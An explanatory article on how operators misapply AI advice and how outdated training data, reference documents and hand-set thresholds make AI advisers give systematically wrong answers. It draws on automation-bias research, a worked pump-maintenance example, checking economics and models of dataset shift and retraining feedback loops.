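# Operator mistakes from misapplied AI advice and from AI systems with outdated data

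## What counts as misapplied advice and as outdated data

AI advice is output from an AI system that a person, the operator, takes into account before deciding or acting. The operator may be a clinician, a pilot, a maintenance engineer or an intelligence analyst. Operators misapply advice when they misread it or follow it without checking it against the case in front of them. Advice that was once right can also become wrong because the world has changed and nobody has updated the data behind it. Both failures can occur together, as when someone follows old advice that a look at the actual patient or machine would have contradicted.

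At work the advice takes a few common forms. A risk score rates a person or thing with a number. The American tool COMPAS, for instance, scores how likely a prison inmate is to reoffend. An alert interrupts the user, as when prescribing software warns a doctor that two drugs interact. A ranked list puts candidates in order, and some systems show only the top of the list. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), a collection of cases from an American non-profit research organisation, describes a face recognition system that returns the name of the closest match in its database with a confidence score. A language model returns a written answer to a typed question.

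In an invented case, a plant runs forty pumps of one model, and its mechanics ask an AI maintenance adviser what torque to use on the housing bolts. The adviser is a language model that a contractor trained on ten years of the plant's work orders and connected to the service manual. It recommends 60 newton-metres, which is right for the steel housing that all forty pumps used to have. The maker has since replaced the steel housing with an aluminium one, which needs 40 newton-metres and whose threads may strip at 60. Twenty-eight pumps now have the aluminium housing, but nobody has changed the adviser, and it still recommends 60 for all forty.

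### Misreading advice, following wrong advice, and taking good advice to the wrong case

Suppose the adviser prints "97% match" beside its answer, and the figure measures how closely the question resembles past work orders. A mechanic who reads this as a 97% chance that 60 is right for this bolt has misread the output.

In medicine, misapplication can be subtler, as when a doctor treats a screening flag as a diagnosis. Most diseases are rare, so developers often rebalance the training set until sick and healthy patients appear in similar numbers. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) warn in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that without a correction such a model over-diagnoses the rare disease, and that related adjustments can make a model good for screening but poor for diagnosis. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a tool catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of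 the healthy patients. It produces 9 true flags and about 50 false ones. A flag is useful as a prompt to look again, but a doctor who reads it as "this patient is ill" will be wrong about five times in six.

Following wrong advice is a different problem. The mechanic at an aluminium pump understands "60", but the figure is wrong. A clearer display would help with the "97%" but not with this error. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

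Sound advice is misapplied when someone uses it for a case, place or purpose for which it does not hold. The figure of 60 remains correct for the twelve pumps that still have steel housings, but a mechanic who asks about one of them and then uses the figure on the aluminium pump beside it has misapplied the advice. Challen and colleagues report that one system for diagnosing eye disease worked on scans from one make of scanner and failed on another until its developers added a step to even out the differences. They also expect a skin-cancer classifier to do worse in screening the general public, because its training photographs showed lesions that doctors had already thought worth a biopsy. Misapplication also includes reading more into an output than it supports.

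Psychologists also sort these errors by what the operator does. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, separates commission errors from omission errors. People make a commission error when they do something wrong because the system advised it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a visible barrier into a closed road. They make an omission error when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them, as when a driver whose low-fuel light has failed runs out of fuel even though the gauge shows empty. Skitka attributes both to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct.

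Skitka's first experiment shows why omission errors should be distinguished from ordinary inattention. Eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flight task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. She told the aided group that the aid could fail but that the other instruments never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for unaided students, whereas ordinary inattention would have shown up in both groups. The aid also gave six directives that the instruments contradicted, and the aided students followed an average of 3.92 of them. The aid still helped on balance, since the aided group responded correctly to more of the 100 events (about 89 against 84). The participants were students at a desk, so their error rates are weak evidence about trained pilots.

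*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* counts an error as one of commission only when the clinician already has contradictory information. Skitka also counts cases where the person never looked for any. Her wider definition suits this subject better because not looking is a large part of the problem. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses "omission" for any missed step and "commission" for any wrong action, whether or not a machine gave advice.

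### Why these are mistakes and not slips

Research on human error distinguishes carrying out a right plan badly from following a wrong plan. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason gives the example of a physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, which is a slip. Using the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease is a mistake. HSE says people who make mistakes "do the wrong thing believing it to be right".

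The mechanic who sets the wrench to 60, tightens the bolts in the proper order and stops at the click has carried out the plan correctly. If the adviser had given 40 and the mechanic had set 60 by accident, that would have been a slip.

Reason divides one large family of mistakes further, and two of his forms fit AI advice closely. In the first, people misapply a normally good rule because they miss the signs against it, as when a family doctor in a flu epidemic takes a child's fever for flu and the child has meningitis. In the second, they apply a bad rule, as a technician did before the Clapham rail disaster when he rewired a signal box and, out of habit, bent old wires back instead of removing them. A mechanic who carries 60 over from a steel pump to an aluminium one misapplies a good rule. If the adviser gives 60 when asked about the aluminium housing, the mechanic gets a bad rule. Outdated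 advice is peculiar because the bad rule used to be good and became bad without anyone changing it.

Mistakes are also harder to catch than slips. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, notes that they "can pass unnoticed for long periods". A slip departs from what the person meant to do, so a glance at the result can expose it, but a mistake matches the intention, and looking over one's own work only confirms that the wrench clicked at 60. Catching a mistake takes a situational check, which compares the advice with the facts of the present case, using a source that does not depend on the AI. The mechanic could read the part number on the housing and find the torque on the sheet that came in the box. Asking the AI again would not count, and neither would opening the manual from which it draws its answers. HSE recommends training in good procedures as the main defence against mistakes,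 but this training works only while the procedures are current.

### Where old information sits

Data are outdated when they no longer match the world and the mismatch changes the right answer. Age alone does not make them outdated. If the maker had only changed the housing's colour, the old work orders would still be usable. Statisticians use the wider term dataset shift for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives, and they distinguish several types.

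An AI system can contain outdated information in its learned parameters, its reference data, or the thresholds and rules that someone set by hand.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They stay fixed until someone trains the model again, so a language model has a knowledge cut-off, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes training data as a snapshot and says that models treat everything in it as if it came from the same moment. A guideline and the later one that replaced it can both affect the parameters, with nothing to rank the newer above the older. In the pump case, ten years of work orders have linked "housing bolts" to "60".

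Reference data are the records a system looks up when it answers. Many language models now work this way, through a method called retrieval-augmented generation: a search step fetches documents, and the model writes its answer with them in view. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$, with a document store $D$, in essence as

$$P(a \mid q, D) = \sum_{d \in D} P(a \mid q, d)\, P_{\text{ret}}(d \mid q, D)$$

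Here $P_{\text{ret}}$ is the weight that the search step puts on document $d$, and $P(a \mid q, d)$ is the chance that the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ when it has that document. The formula has no term for whether $d$ still holds. The weight usually reflects similarity of meaning, which doesn't show whether a document has been amended. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions resemble the question almost equally, so the search cannot distinguish them without some other signal. The old and new manual pages on housing bolts would differ by about as much as these two versions.

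An outdated document can also cause a model to answer incorrectly when it would have been right without it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance in medicine, law, software or platform policy had reversed. They then supplied one superseded document for each question that a model had answered correctly unaided. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model lost 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model lost 37%. The models followed current documents in 97–100% of trials, so they could use documents but were poor at telling which were outdated. A live search might also return the new version, which would change these rates.

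Thresholds and rules are the hardest of these places to notice. Suppose the adviser also warns the supervisor whenever a mechanic logs a torque outside 55 to 65. On an aluminium pump, the warning now goes off for correct work at 40 but not at 60, when someone should step in. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes how such remnants arise. In one example, engineers freeze a copy of a lookup table so that untested changes cannot disrupt the model, and the copy becomes outdated. In another, a company introduces new product numbers while its model still relies on the old ones for some products. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model loses an input it still depended on.

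Retraining fits the parameters again on newer data, so it can repair them only if such data exist. Challen and colleagues point out that when regulators withdraw a drug, an engineer can edit a rule-based system by hand, whereas a learned model has no past cases of the new practice to learn from. Similarly, the plant has no work orders at 40 when the aluminium housing arrives. It may not get many later, because mechanics who follow the adviser will log 60, and retraining on those logs would reproduce the old setting. Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop, in which a model influences its own future training data.

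In a small experiment, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026, *Engram Injection*) trained add-on modules for a language model of about three billion parameters to store facts that change over time. They asked 62 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair from before an update and one from after it. The modules got no pair right, while the same base model got all 62 right when a search step supplied four dated records. This doesn't settle how well fully retraining a large model would work, but it shows that putting new facts into parameters can fail where supplying dated records succeeds.

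For the reference data and the hand-set limits, retraining is the wrong tool altogether.

| Where the old setting sits | Form in the pump case | Effect of retraining | Direct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned parameters | Associations from ten years of work orders at 60 | Can remove it, given enough correct examples at 40 | New training examples |
| Reference data | The old page in the service manual | None | Replace the page or mark it as superseded |
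| Thresholds and rules | The warning outside 55 to 65 | None, and a retrained model may no longer fit old thresholds | Reset the limits by hand |

Sculley and colleagues caution that a cut-off tuned to one version of a model's scores may be invalid for the next. So a team can retrain the model in good faith but leave the manual page unchanged, and mechanics can end up still using the old cut-off of 60.

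### Random and systematic error

A slightly loose torque wrench set to 40 newton-metres might stop anywhere between 37 and 43. This error is random, so some bolts end up a little tight and others a little slack, and the average is about right. The adviser's error on the aluminium pumps is systematic, because its figure is 20 newton-metres too high for all twenty-eight. The error of a single piece of advice is $b + \varepsilon$, where $b$ is the constant systematic error and $\varepsilon$ is random error that scatters around zero. Averaging over $n$ independent cases shrinks the random error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ but does not change $b$.

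Outdated data produce systematic errors because every answer affected by a change draws on the same old record, and because the change went in a particular direction. Challen and colleagues cite a model that predicted acute kidney injury in hospital patients. As the condition became less common, the model's false alarms rose because it still assumed the earlier, higher rate. Language models' errors are slightly less regular, since their wording is partly random and the same question may produce 60 one day and 40 the next, but the wrong answers still tend towards the old figure.

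Reason similarly notes that people's errors recur in predictable forms and that some situations trap one person after another. British railway studies found that a relatively small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases in which trains passed a signal at danger, which pointed to badly placed or inconspicuous signals more than to careless drivers. An outdated record is a similar trap, as likely to mislead careful mechanics as careless ones. The advice still works for anyone working on a steel pump, so the adviser keeps a partly good track record that may encourage trust. Comparing notes with colleagues gives no warning either, because three mechanics who each ask the adviser will all get the answer 60 from the same old data.

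## When an operator should check AI advice, and why checking declines

A situational check takes time, and a mechanic who tested every answer against the manufacturer's documentation would have little use for an adviser. Operators therefore have to choose which answers to check. A simple rule is to check an answer when the expected loss the check would prevent outweighs the time it takes. This rule can also explain how a sensible person stops checking and then fails to start again.

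### What a check is worth

Let $p$ be the chance that a piece of advice is wrong, $L$ the loss if the operator acts on wrong advice, $c$ the cost of a check, and $d$ the chance that a check reveals an error when there is one. An operator who never checks loses $pL$ per decision on average. An operator who checks pays $c$ every time and still suffers the loss when the check misses the error, so the average cost is $c + p(1-d)L$. Checking is cheaper when

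$$c + p(1-d)L < pL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \times d \times L > c$$

The product $p \times d \times L$ is the expected saving. The rule leaves out the chance that a check leads someone to reject correct advice, and it assumes that an error found in time causes no further loss.

Suppose a wrong figure costs the plant 50,000 dollars in repairs and lost production. A check costs 200 dollars, because the pump stands idle while the mechanic finds the part number and the maker's sheet. The check catches eight errors in ten. While its data are current, the adviser is wrong on one maintenance question in 500, so $p$ is 0.002. The expected saving from a check is 80 dollars, which is less than the check costs, so it makes sense to skip it.

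Then the maker changes the housing, and the adviser is wrong on one question in 50. With $p$ at 0.02, a check saves an expected 800 dollars, so each skipped check loses 600 dollars on average, net of the cost of checking. The adviser's error rate is now above the break-even point of $c/(dL)$, or 0.005, but its answers look the same as before. A mechanic who learned the earlier error rate will keep skipping checks after the adviser's data are out of date.

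### Why the second source has to be independent

The figure of 0.8 for $d$ assumes that the maker's sheet doesn't share the adviser's errors. Suppose the plant replaces the paper sheets with a tablet that takes its torque figures from the same service manual as the adviser. The mechanic looks at the tablet, sees 60 again and tightens the bolt. If the tablet repeats a share $s$ of the adviser's errors, and mechanics catch 80% of the errors on which the two sources disagree, then $d = 0.8(1-s)$. If the tablet repeats seven in eight of the adviser's errors, $d$ falls to 0.1.

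| Situation | $p$ | $d$ | Expected saving | Net gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current data, maker's sheet | 0.002 | 0.8 | 80 | −120 |
| Outdated data, maker's sheet | 0.02 | 0.8 | 800 | +600 |
| Outdated data, tablet with the same records | 0.02 | 0.1 | 100 | −100 |

With the tablet, the check is no longer worth doing, although the advice is wrong ten times as often as it was when skipping the check made sense. The plant would do better to restore the maker's sheet than to order more checks.

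The independence of a check matters as much as its frequency, because a team that checks a fraction $f$ of its decisions catches a fraction $f \times d$ of the errors, where $d$ is the chance that a check detects an error. If 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, checking all of them against the tablet catches two errors ($d = 0.1$) and costs 200,000 dollars. Checking a random one in eight against the maker's sheet also catches two on average ($d = 0.8$), but costs 25,000 dollars.

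Checking against a copy also gives false comfort. When a check finds no error, the chance that the advice is still wrong is $p(1-d)/(1-pd)$. That chance is about 0.4% after checking the maker's sheet but 1.8% after checking the tablet, barely below the 2% before the check. A mechanic who thinks the tablet is independent will believe the chance is about 0.4% when it is 1.8%.

The tablet can even hide the adviser's decline. Before the housing changed, 1,000 checks against the sheet exposed 1.6 errors on average, and afterwards 1,000 checks against the tablet expose 2. A supervisor who counts the errors mechanics report would see almost no difference.

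Designers of industrial plants faced a similar problem long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on people who supervise automatic processes, Bainbridge (1983) asks how an operator who depends on computer-generated displays can tell whether the computer is working. She calls it "ironic but sensible" to wire the main instruments directly to their displays and use software only for the quantitative detail, so that the operator has some readings that do not pass through the computer.

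### Why operators check less as the system improves

Bainbridge argues that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate, and that watching the machine is one of the worst of them. She cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. Engineers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

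Bainbridge also finds a contradiction in the operator's job. A company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether its decisions are acceptable. She calls this "an impossible task". A situational check partly avoids this problem, because a mechanic can read a part number without being able to reproduce the adviser's reasoning. The vigilance studies also fit operators who watch a quiet display better than they fit the mechanic, who asks a question and gets an answer.

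Bainbridge's points about skill apply more directly. People find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, and an operator who follows advice gets little practice working out what to do. She feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. In terms of the rule, lost skill lowers $d$, because a mechanic who has always asked the adviser is less likely to sense that 60 is too much for aluminium. It also raises $c$, because the mechanic needs longer to find and read the right sheet.

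A control system can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems "should fail obviously". An AI adviser with an outdated manual page doesn't fail obviously, because its wrong answers have the same form as its right ones and arrive just as quickly.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 defined misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as neglect of automation that would have helped. Misuse can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. It depends on workload, on how reliable and consistent the system is, and on how clearly it displays its state. Disuse commonly begins with false alarms, which often arise because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Designers and managers commit what Parasuraman and Riley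 called abuse when they automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. On this account, an operator who doesn't check may be doing what the design of the job encourages.

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See use trust to explain how experience affects behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides people when a system is too complex to understand completely, and it serves them well when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call this match calibration, though statisticians use that word for the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted event happens. When people trust a system beyond its capability, they tend to misuse it. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene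 when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Trust must do more than match the system's capability on average, and Lee and See add two requirements that bear on outdated data. One is temporal specificity, which means that trust follows changes in the system's capability as they happen. Suppose the mechanic remembers 1,000 answers with two errors and gives every answer equal weight. After the housing changes, the remembered error rate passes the break-even point of 0.005 only after another 200 decisions, even if the mechanic learns of every error. At 600 dollars a decision, those 200 skipped checks cost 120,000 dollars.

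Functional specificity means trusting the system more for some tasks than for others. Suppose 26 of every 1,000 questions concern housing bolts, and the adviser now gets 18 of them wrong because 28 of the 40 pumps have aluminium housings. It still makes about two errors on the other 974 questions. Checking all 1,000 answers saves about 600,000 dollars net. Checking only the 26 saves about 720,000, because checks on the other questions cost more than they save. The mechanic can limit checks this way only after learning that housing bolts are the problem, and can't learn that from the adviser's overall accuracy.

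Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor guide to whether people check. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed research on whether people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect and act on the difference. A mechanic who accepts everything from an adviser with a 0.2% error rate will be right 99.8% of the time without this ability. Of the 729 search results, 22 studies met the review's criteria, which included objective measures of this kind of reliance. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so they give little support for claims about experienced operators.

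Trust alone does not explain why checking declines, because attention also matters. In a 2010 review of complacency and automation bias, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Since checking takes attention from other tasks, $c$ includes whatever the operator neglects during the check. Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer aid, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

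### Whether rare checking is a bias

The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator with limited attention may be right to check a reliable system only rarely. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as writing that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They held that a missed signal alone doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who looks at each instrument exactly as often as is worthwhile will miss some. To prove complacency, an investigator would first have to work out the best rate of looking and then show that the operator looked less often than that.

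Under the checking rule, a mechanic is right to skip the check at $p = 0.002$. One answer in 500 will still be wrong, though, and an inquiry that begins with the stripped thread will find that the mechanic did not check. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, makes the same point about a perfectly informed user. Suppose an AI is correct 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and the best policy is to accept its answers unchecked. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a partly right one as a half, this user scores 0.15 for over-reliance without having made a bad choice.

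Attempts to measure complacency as a trait have also given odd results. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the failures of an automated system with constant reliability, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The scores predicted the wrong group, so they would not help an investigator identify who was likely to miss failures.

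Some evidence, however, suggests that operators monitor inefficiently. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best rate of looking for a simulated flight with one automated task. In that model, the best rate was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to earlier data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation showed the more "expensive" monitoring behaviour. The conclusion that this was inefficient depends on the penalties that the model assigns to looking and missing. The finding about reliability need not conflict with the checking rule, under which an operator should check at both $p = 0.02$ and $p = 0.2$.

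The better reply to Moray and Inagaki is that the operator reasons well but cannot see $p$ change. In *The Problem of Prevention*, an economics paper on disasters, Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue that people often take too little care because of rational calculation, and that part of the problem comes from good experience with risks they poorly understand. The mechanic's record of trouble-free answers is such an experience. Every skipped check leaves that record looking clean, because an error that nobody finds does not enter it, and if a stripped thread leaks months later, the mechanic may never trace it to the adviser.

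Checking therefore also gives the operator information about $p$, a benefit the rule omits. At $p = 0.02$ and $d = 0.8$, an operator needs about 63 checks on average to find the first error. That takes 63 decisions for someone who checks every answer and about 1,250 for someone who checks one in twenty, while someone who never checks learns of an error only through the damage it causes. While the data are current, checking one answer in twenty costs a net 6 dollars per decision, a small price for protection against a later loss of 600 dollars. Experiments would have to show whether people notice a decline in quality, but by this arithmetic even a fully rational operator could miss it.

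Rarely checking AI advice can be sensible when the habit forms and harmful a year later, without any lapse by the operator in between. Moray and Inagaki are therefore right that the operator isn't necessarily to blame, though their critics are right that the habit can be dangerous.

### How skipping can spread through a group

Operators also watch their colleagues. Biswas used an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple decision-makers follow the same rules, to study the possible effects. The model has 400 agents on a network and runs for 100 rounds. In each round, an agent can do the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. Each agent estimates how often the AI is correct, partly right or wrong, and updates that estimate from experience. An agent that checks learns how good the answer was, while one that skips the check gets a weaker signal, biased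 towards optimism.

The social part of the model lies in how an agent values accepting an answer unchecked:

$$U_A = \tau - c_A + s\pi$$

Here $\tau$ is the agent's trust, the score it expects from the AI on a scale where a correct answer earns 1. The cost of using the AI is $c_A$, and $\pi$ is the share of the agent's neighbours who skipped checking in the last round, weighted by their influence. The strength of social proof, the tendency to see a behaviour as acceptable because others do it, is $s$. Agents choose options with higher values more often.

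When Biswas raised $s$ from 0 to 0.6 with a poor AI and hard tasks, checking fell from 29% of decisions to 0.2% and the over-reliance score rose from 0.30 to 0.52. Connecting the agents did not by itself have this effect. When they could learn from one another's experience but social proof was switched off, their levels of trust converged, while over-reliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 on every network Biswas compared. Checking declined gradually, with no tipping point, which Biswas notes would make the decline harder to notice in a real workplace.

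The size of the collapse depends a good deal on Biswas's settings. Choices in the model are so sensitive to value that at $s = 0.6$, if all of an agent's neighbours skip, its odds of skipping rather than checking rise by a factor of $e^{6}$, or about 400. Near-total collapse is unsurprising under that much pressure. It is less obvious that contact between users would have so little effect without that pressure.

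Similar caution applies to the remedies that Biswas tried. Biswas started from a population with $s$ at 0.3 that checked 4% of its decisions. Cutting the cost parameter for checking to a quarter of its value raised the rate only to 12%. Making other people's checks visible raised it to 100%, but Biswas gave this influence a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of the harmful one, and weaker settings brought only a partial recovery. In a separate sensitivity analysis for a poor AI and hard tasks, the cost of checking was the most influential factor, so the model's results are no reason to dismiss it.

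These results all come from simulation, and Biswas offers them as hypotheses to test on real users. The model holds the AI's quality fixed during each run, so it doesn't represent data going out of date. It also assumes that every agent that checks learns the truth about the AI. Mechanics who check against a tablet that copies the adviser's manual would have no such guarantee. They could check often, watch their colleagues do the same, and grow more confident in a wrong figure.

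## How outdated data turn into repeated mistakes

When the maker changed the pump housing, the AI adviser's error rate rose tenfold because its training data still described the old housing. The type of mismatch determines which answers are wrong and whether anyone is likely to notice.

### What can change

Write $x$ for the information a model receives about a case and $y$ for the correct answer. The joint distribution $P(x, y)$ gives the frequency of every combination of the two, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a fever and a fast pulse and also have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It splits into factors in two ways:

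$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

The joint distribution of inputs and answers, $P(x, y)$, can be written as $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)P(x \mid y)$. In the first version, $P(x)$ is how common the inputs are, and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each answer is for given inputs. In the second, $P(y)$ is how common each answer is, and $P(x \mid y)$ describes what the inputs look like when that answer is correct. Dataset shift means that $P(x, y)$ has changed from what it was in the training data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts shifts by the factor that changes.

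In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. Guan and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones, for whom the same readings still indicate the same diagnosis. The shift would not harm a model that had learned $P(y \mid x)$ perfectly. But real models fit best where they had many training examples, and this one may have had few from patients around thirty.

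In prior shift, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ does not. During a flu outbreak, more patients have flu, but their symptoms are the same as before. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that $P(y \mid x)$ can change in this case. For example, a cough is stronger evidence of flu during an outbreak than before it.

In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, after which a lender should judge the same application differently. Real changes often mix types of shift. The paper counts rising wages as covariate shift because the incomes on application forms go up, but if a salary of $40,000 buys less than it used to, an applicant who earns it may also be a worse risk than before,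 which is concept drift.

The type of shift can also depend on what the model receives. If a mechanic types only "housing bolts" and the pump model, the new aluminium housing causes concept drift because the same question now has a different answer. If the mechanic also types the new part number, the input itself is new and the shift is in $P(x)$. Software can flag a part number that never occurred in the training data, but it can't tell from the input alone that the answer to a familiar question has changed.

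The term "concept drift" has no settled meaning. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses it for any change in the joint distribution, so two papers with the term in their titles may be about different problems.

### An alarm that gets worse without changing

Suppose a plant uses a vibration alarm to find failing bearings. The alarm goes off for 90% of failing bearings (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of sound ones (its specificity). When the plant installs it, 20% of the bearings it tests are failing. The plant then switches to a better make of bearing, and the share falls to 5%. This is prior shift, because the share of failing bearings has changed while failing bearings still vibrate as they always did.

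If $\pi$ is the share of cases that are positive, the chance that an alert is right is

$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Per 1,000 bearings tested | 20% failing | 5% failing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 180 | 45 |
| False alerts | 80 | 95 |
| Failing bearings missed | 20 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 69% | 32% |
| Share of all bearings judged correctly | 90% | 90% |

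An operator who strips down a pump at every alert used to find a failing bearing about two times in three, but now finds one only about one time in three. The alarm's overall accuracy is still 90%, because the extra false alerts exactly offset the drop in missed failures. A manager who monitors only that figure would have no reason to warn anyone.

Someone who knows the new failure rate can correct for this. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the adjustment, which follows from Bayes' theorem. In the bearing case, the odds that an alert is right were 180 to 80, or 2.25. The odds that any bearing is failing have fallen from 0.25 to about 0.053, so the correction multiplies 2.25 by 0.053/0.25, giving odds of about 0.47, or a probability of 32%. Because the correction multiplies every case's odds by the same number, it doesn't change their order, so a risk model can still rank patients well when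 all its percentages are wrong.

### How a list of records goes out of date

Reference data need a different model, because they consist of separate entries that are each true or false. The entries might be addresses, the positions of masts in a terrain database or pages in a service manual. Suppose all of them are correct at the start and become false at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year. If $R(t)$ is the share still correct after $t$ years, then $dR/dt = -\lambda R$, which gives $R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$. The share that is wrong is

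$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

If we assume that $\lambda$ is 3% a year, about 19% of the records are wrong after seven years. Multiplying 3% by seven gives 21%, which is slightly too high because a record that is already wrong cannot become wrong again.

The formula assumes that nobody corrects or adds records, that a false record never becomes true again, and that every record is equally likely to change. It still gives the expected share when many records change at once, as when a single decision by a manufacturer makes twenty-eight entries false in a day, though the actual share in any particular list may be far from that.

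The least realistic assumption is that all records become false at the same rate. Suppose 90% of records become false at 1% a year and the other 10% at 21%, so that the average rate starts at 3%. After seven years, 14% of all records are false, but 77% of the fast-changing ones are. Operators may also need the fast-changing records most, since they have more reason to look up a recently modified unit than one they have known for years. If half of all look-ups are for fast-changing records, about 42% of look-ups return a false record.

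Errors cluster in this way because an outdated list is wrong about exactly the entries that have changed, so a list that is 81% correct overall is not 81% reliable for each entry. Models can have the same problem. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) separates global covariate shift, which affects the whole population, from local shift, which affects only some regions of it. An average over all cases understates a local failure, so an operator who works mostly in the affected region will get much worse advice than the average suggests.

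### Why the same error appears at different sites

Suppose five plants each ask a different expert a question that each expert gets wrong 2% of the time, and the experts' errors are independent. The chance that all five are wrong is $0.02^5$, or about three in a billion. If the plants instead use one adviser with the same error rate, and it gives them all the same answer, the chance that all five get a wrong answer is 2%.

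Prior shift causes errors that are less uniform across hospitals. Guan and colleagues describe a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used at one where 20% do. If nothing else differs, a patient at the second hospital with a true risk of 50% gets a score of about 31%. Scores are too low for every doctor there, and would be too high for every doctor at a hospital where fewer than 10% of patients have sepsis. The two hospitals might find the error if they compared their scores with their patients' outcomes.

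### When wrong advice confirms itself

Retraining on recent data works badly as a fix when the system's earlier advice has shaped that data, as when mechanics follow the adviser and log 60 on aluminium pumps. Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, describe the same problem in medicine, when clinicians accept wrong recommendations and the algorithm learns the same mistakes again.

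How long an error survives depends on how often operators depart from the advice. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, models repeated retraining as

$$f_{t+1} = \alpha f^{*} + \beta f_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the model's prediction after $t$ rounds, $f^{*}$ is a signal in the outcome that does not depend on the model, $\alpha$ is the strength of that signal, and $\beta$ is the strength of the model's influence. In the pump case, $f^{*}$ is the correct 40 newton-metres. If mechanics follow the adviser on a share $\beta$ of jobs and use the maker's sheet on the rest, then $\alpha = 1 - \beta$. If each retraining also sets the adviser's figure to the average of the latest logs for aluminium pumps, the error in that figure, initially 20, is $20\beta^t$ after $t$ rounds.

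If mechanics check half their jobs, the error falls to 0.6 newton-metres after five retrainings. If they check one job in twenty, the error is still 15.5 newton-metres after five retrainings and takes fourteen to halve. If nobody checks, the adviser keeps recommending 60 newton-metres no matter how often it is retrained.

The assumption that the adviser averages the logged answers is also optimistic. If it instead repeated the most common answer in the logs, it would not improve at all as long as mechanics followed it on more than half their jobs.

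Hardt's own conclusion is more hopeful. With a suitable penalty on large predictions, retraining converges to the direction of the stable signal even when the model's influence is much stronger than the signal. The predictions then have the right sizes relative to each other, but they may all be off by the same factor. That may be enough for one of Hardt's examples, a video site that predicts watch time to rank better videos first. But a torque has to be right in newton-metres, and an error in scale could still damage the threads.

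Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, used intensive-care records to simulate how a model's mistakes can enter the data used to update it. Their model predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours, and they updated it year by year. In the simulation, a false prediction of death led clinicians to switch the patient to palliative care. The patient then died, and the prediction was recorded as correct. The model became worse at predicting deaths, but its performance measured against the recorded outcomes could look stable or even improve. In most runs, Adam and colleagues assumed that every false alarm had this effect, which they call a worst case. Their results show how the process works, but they don't show how quickly it would happen in a hospital.

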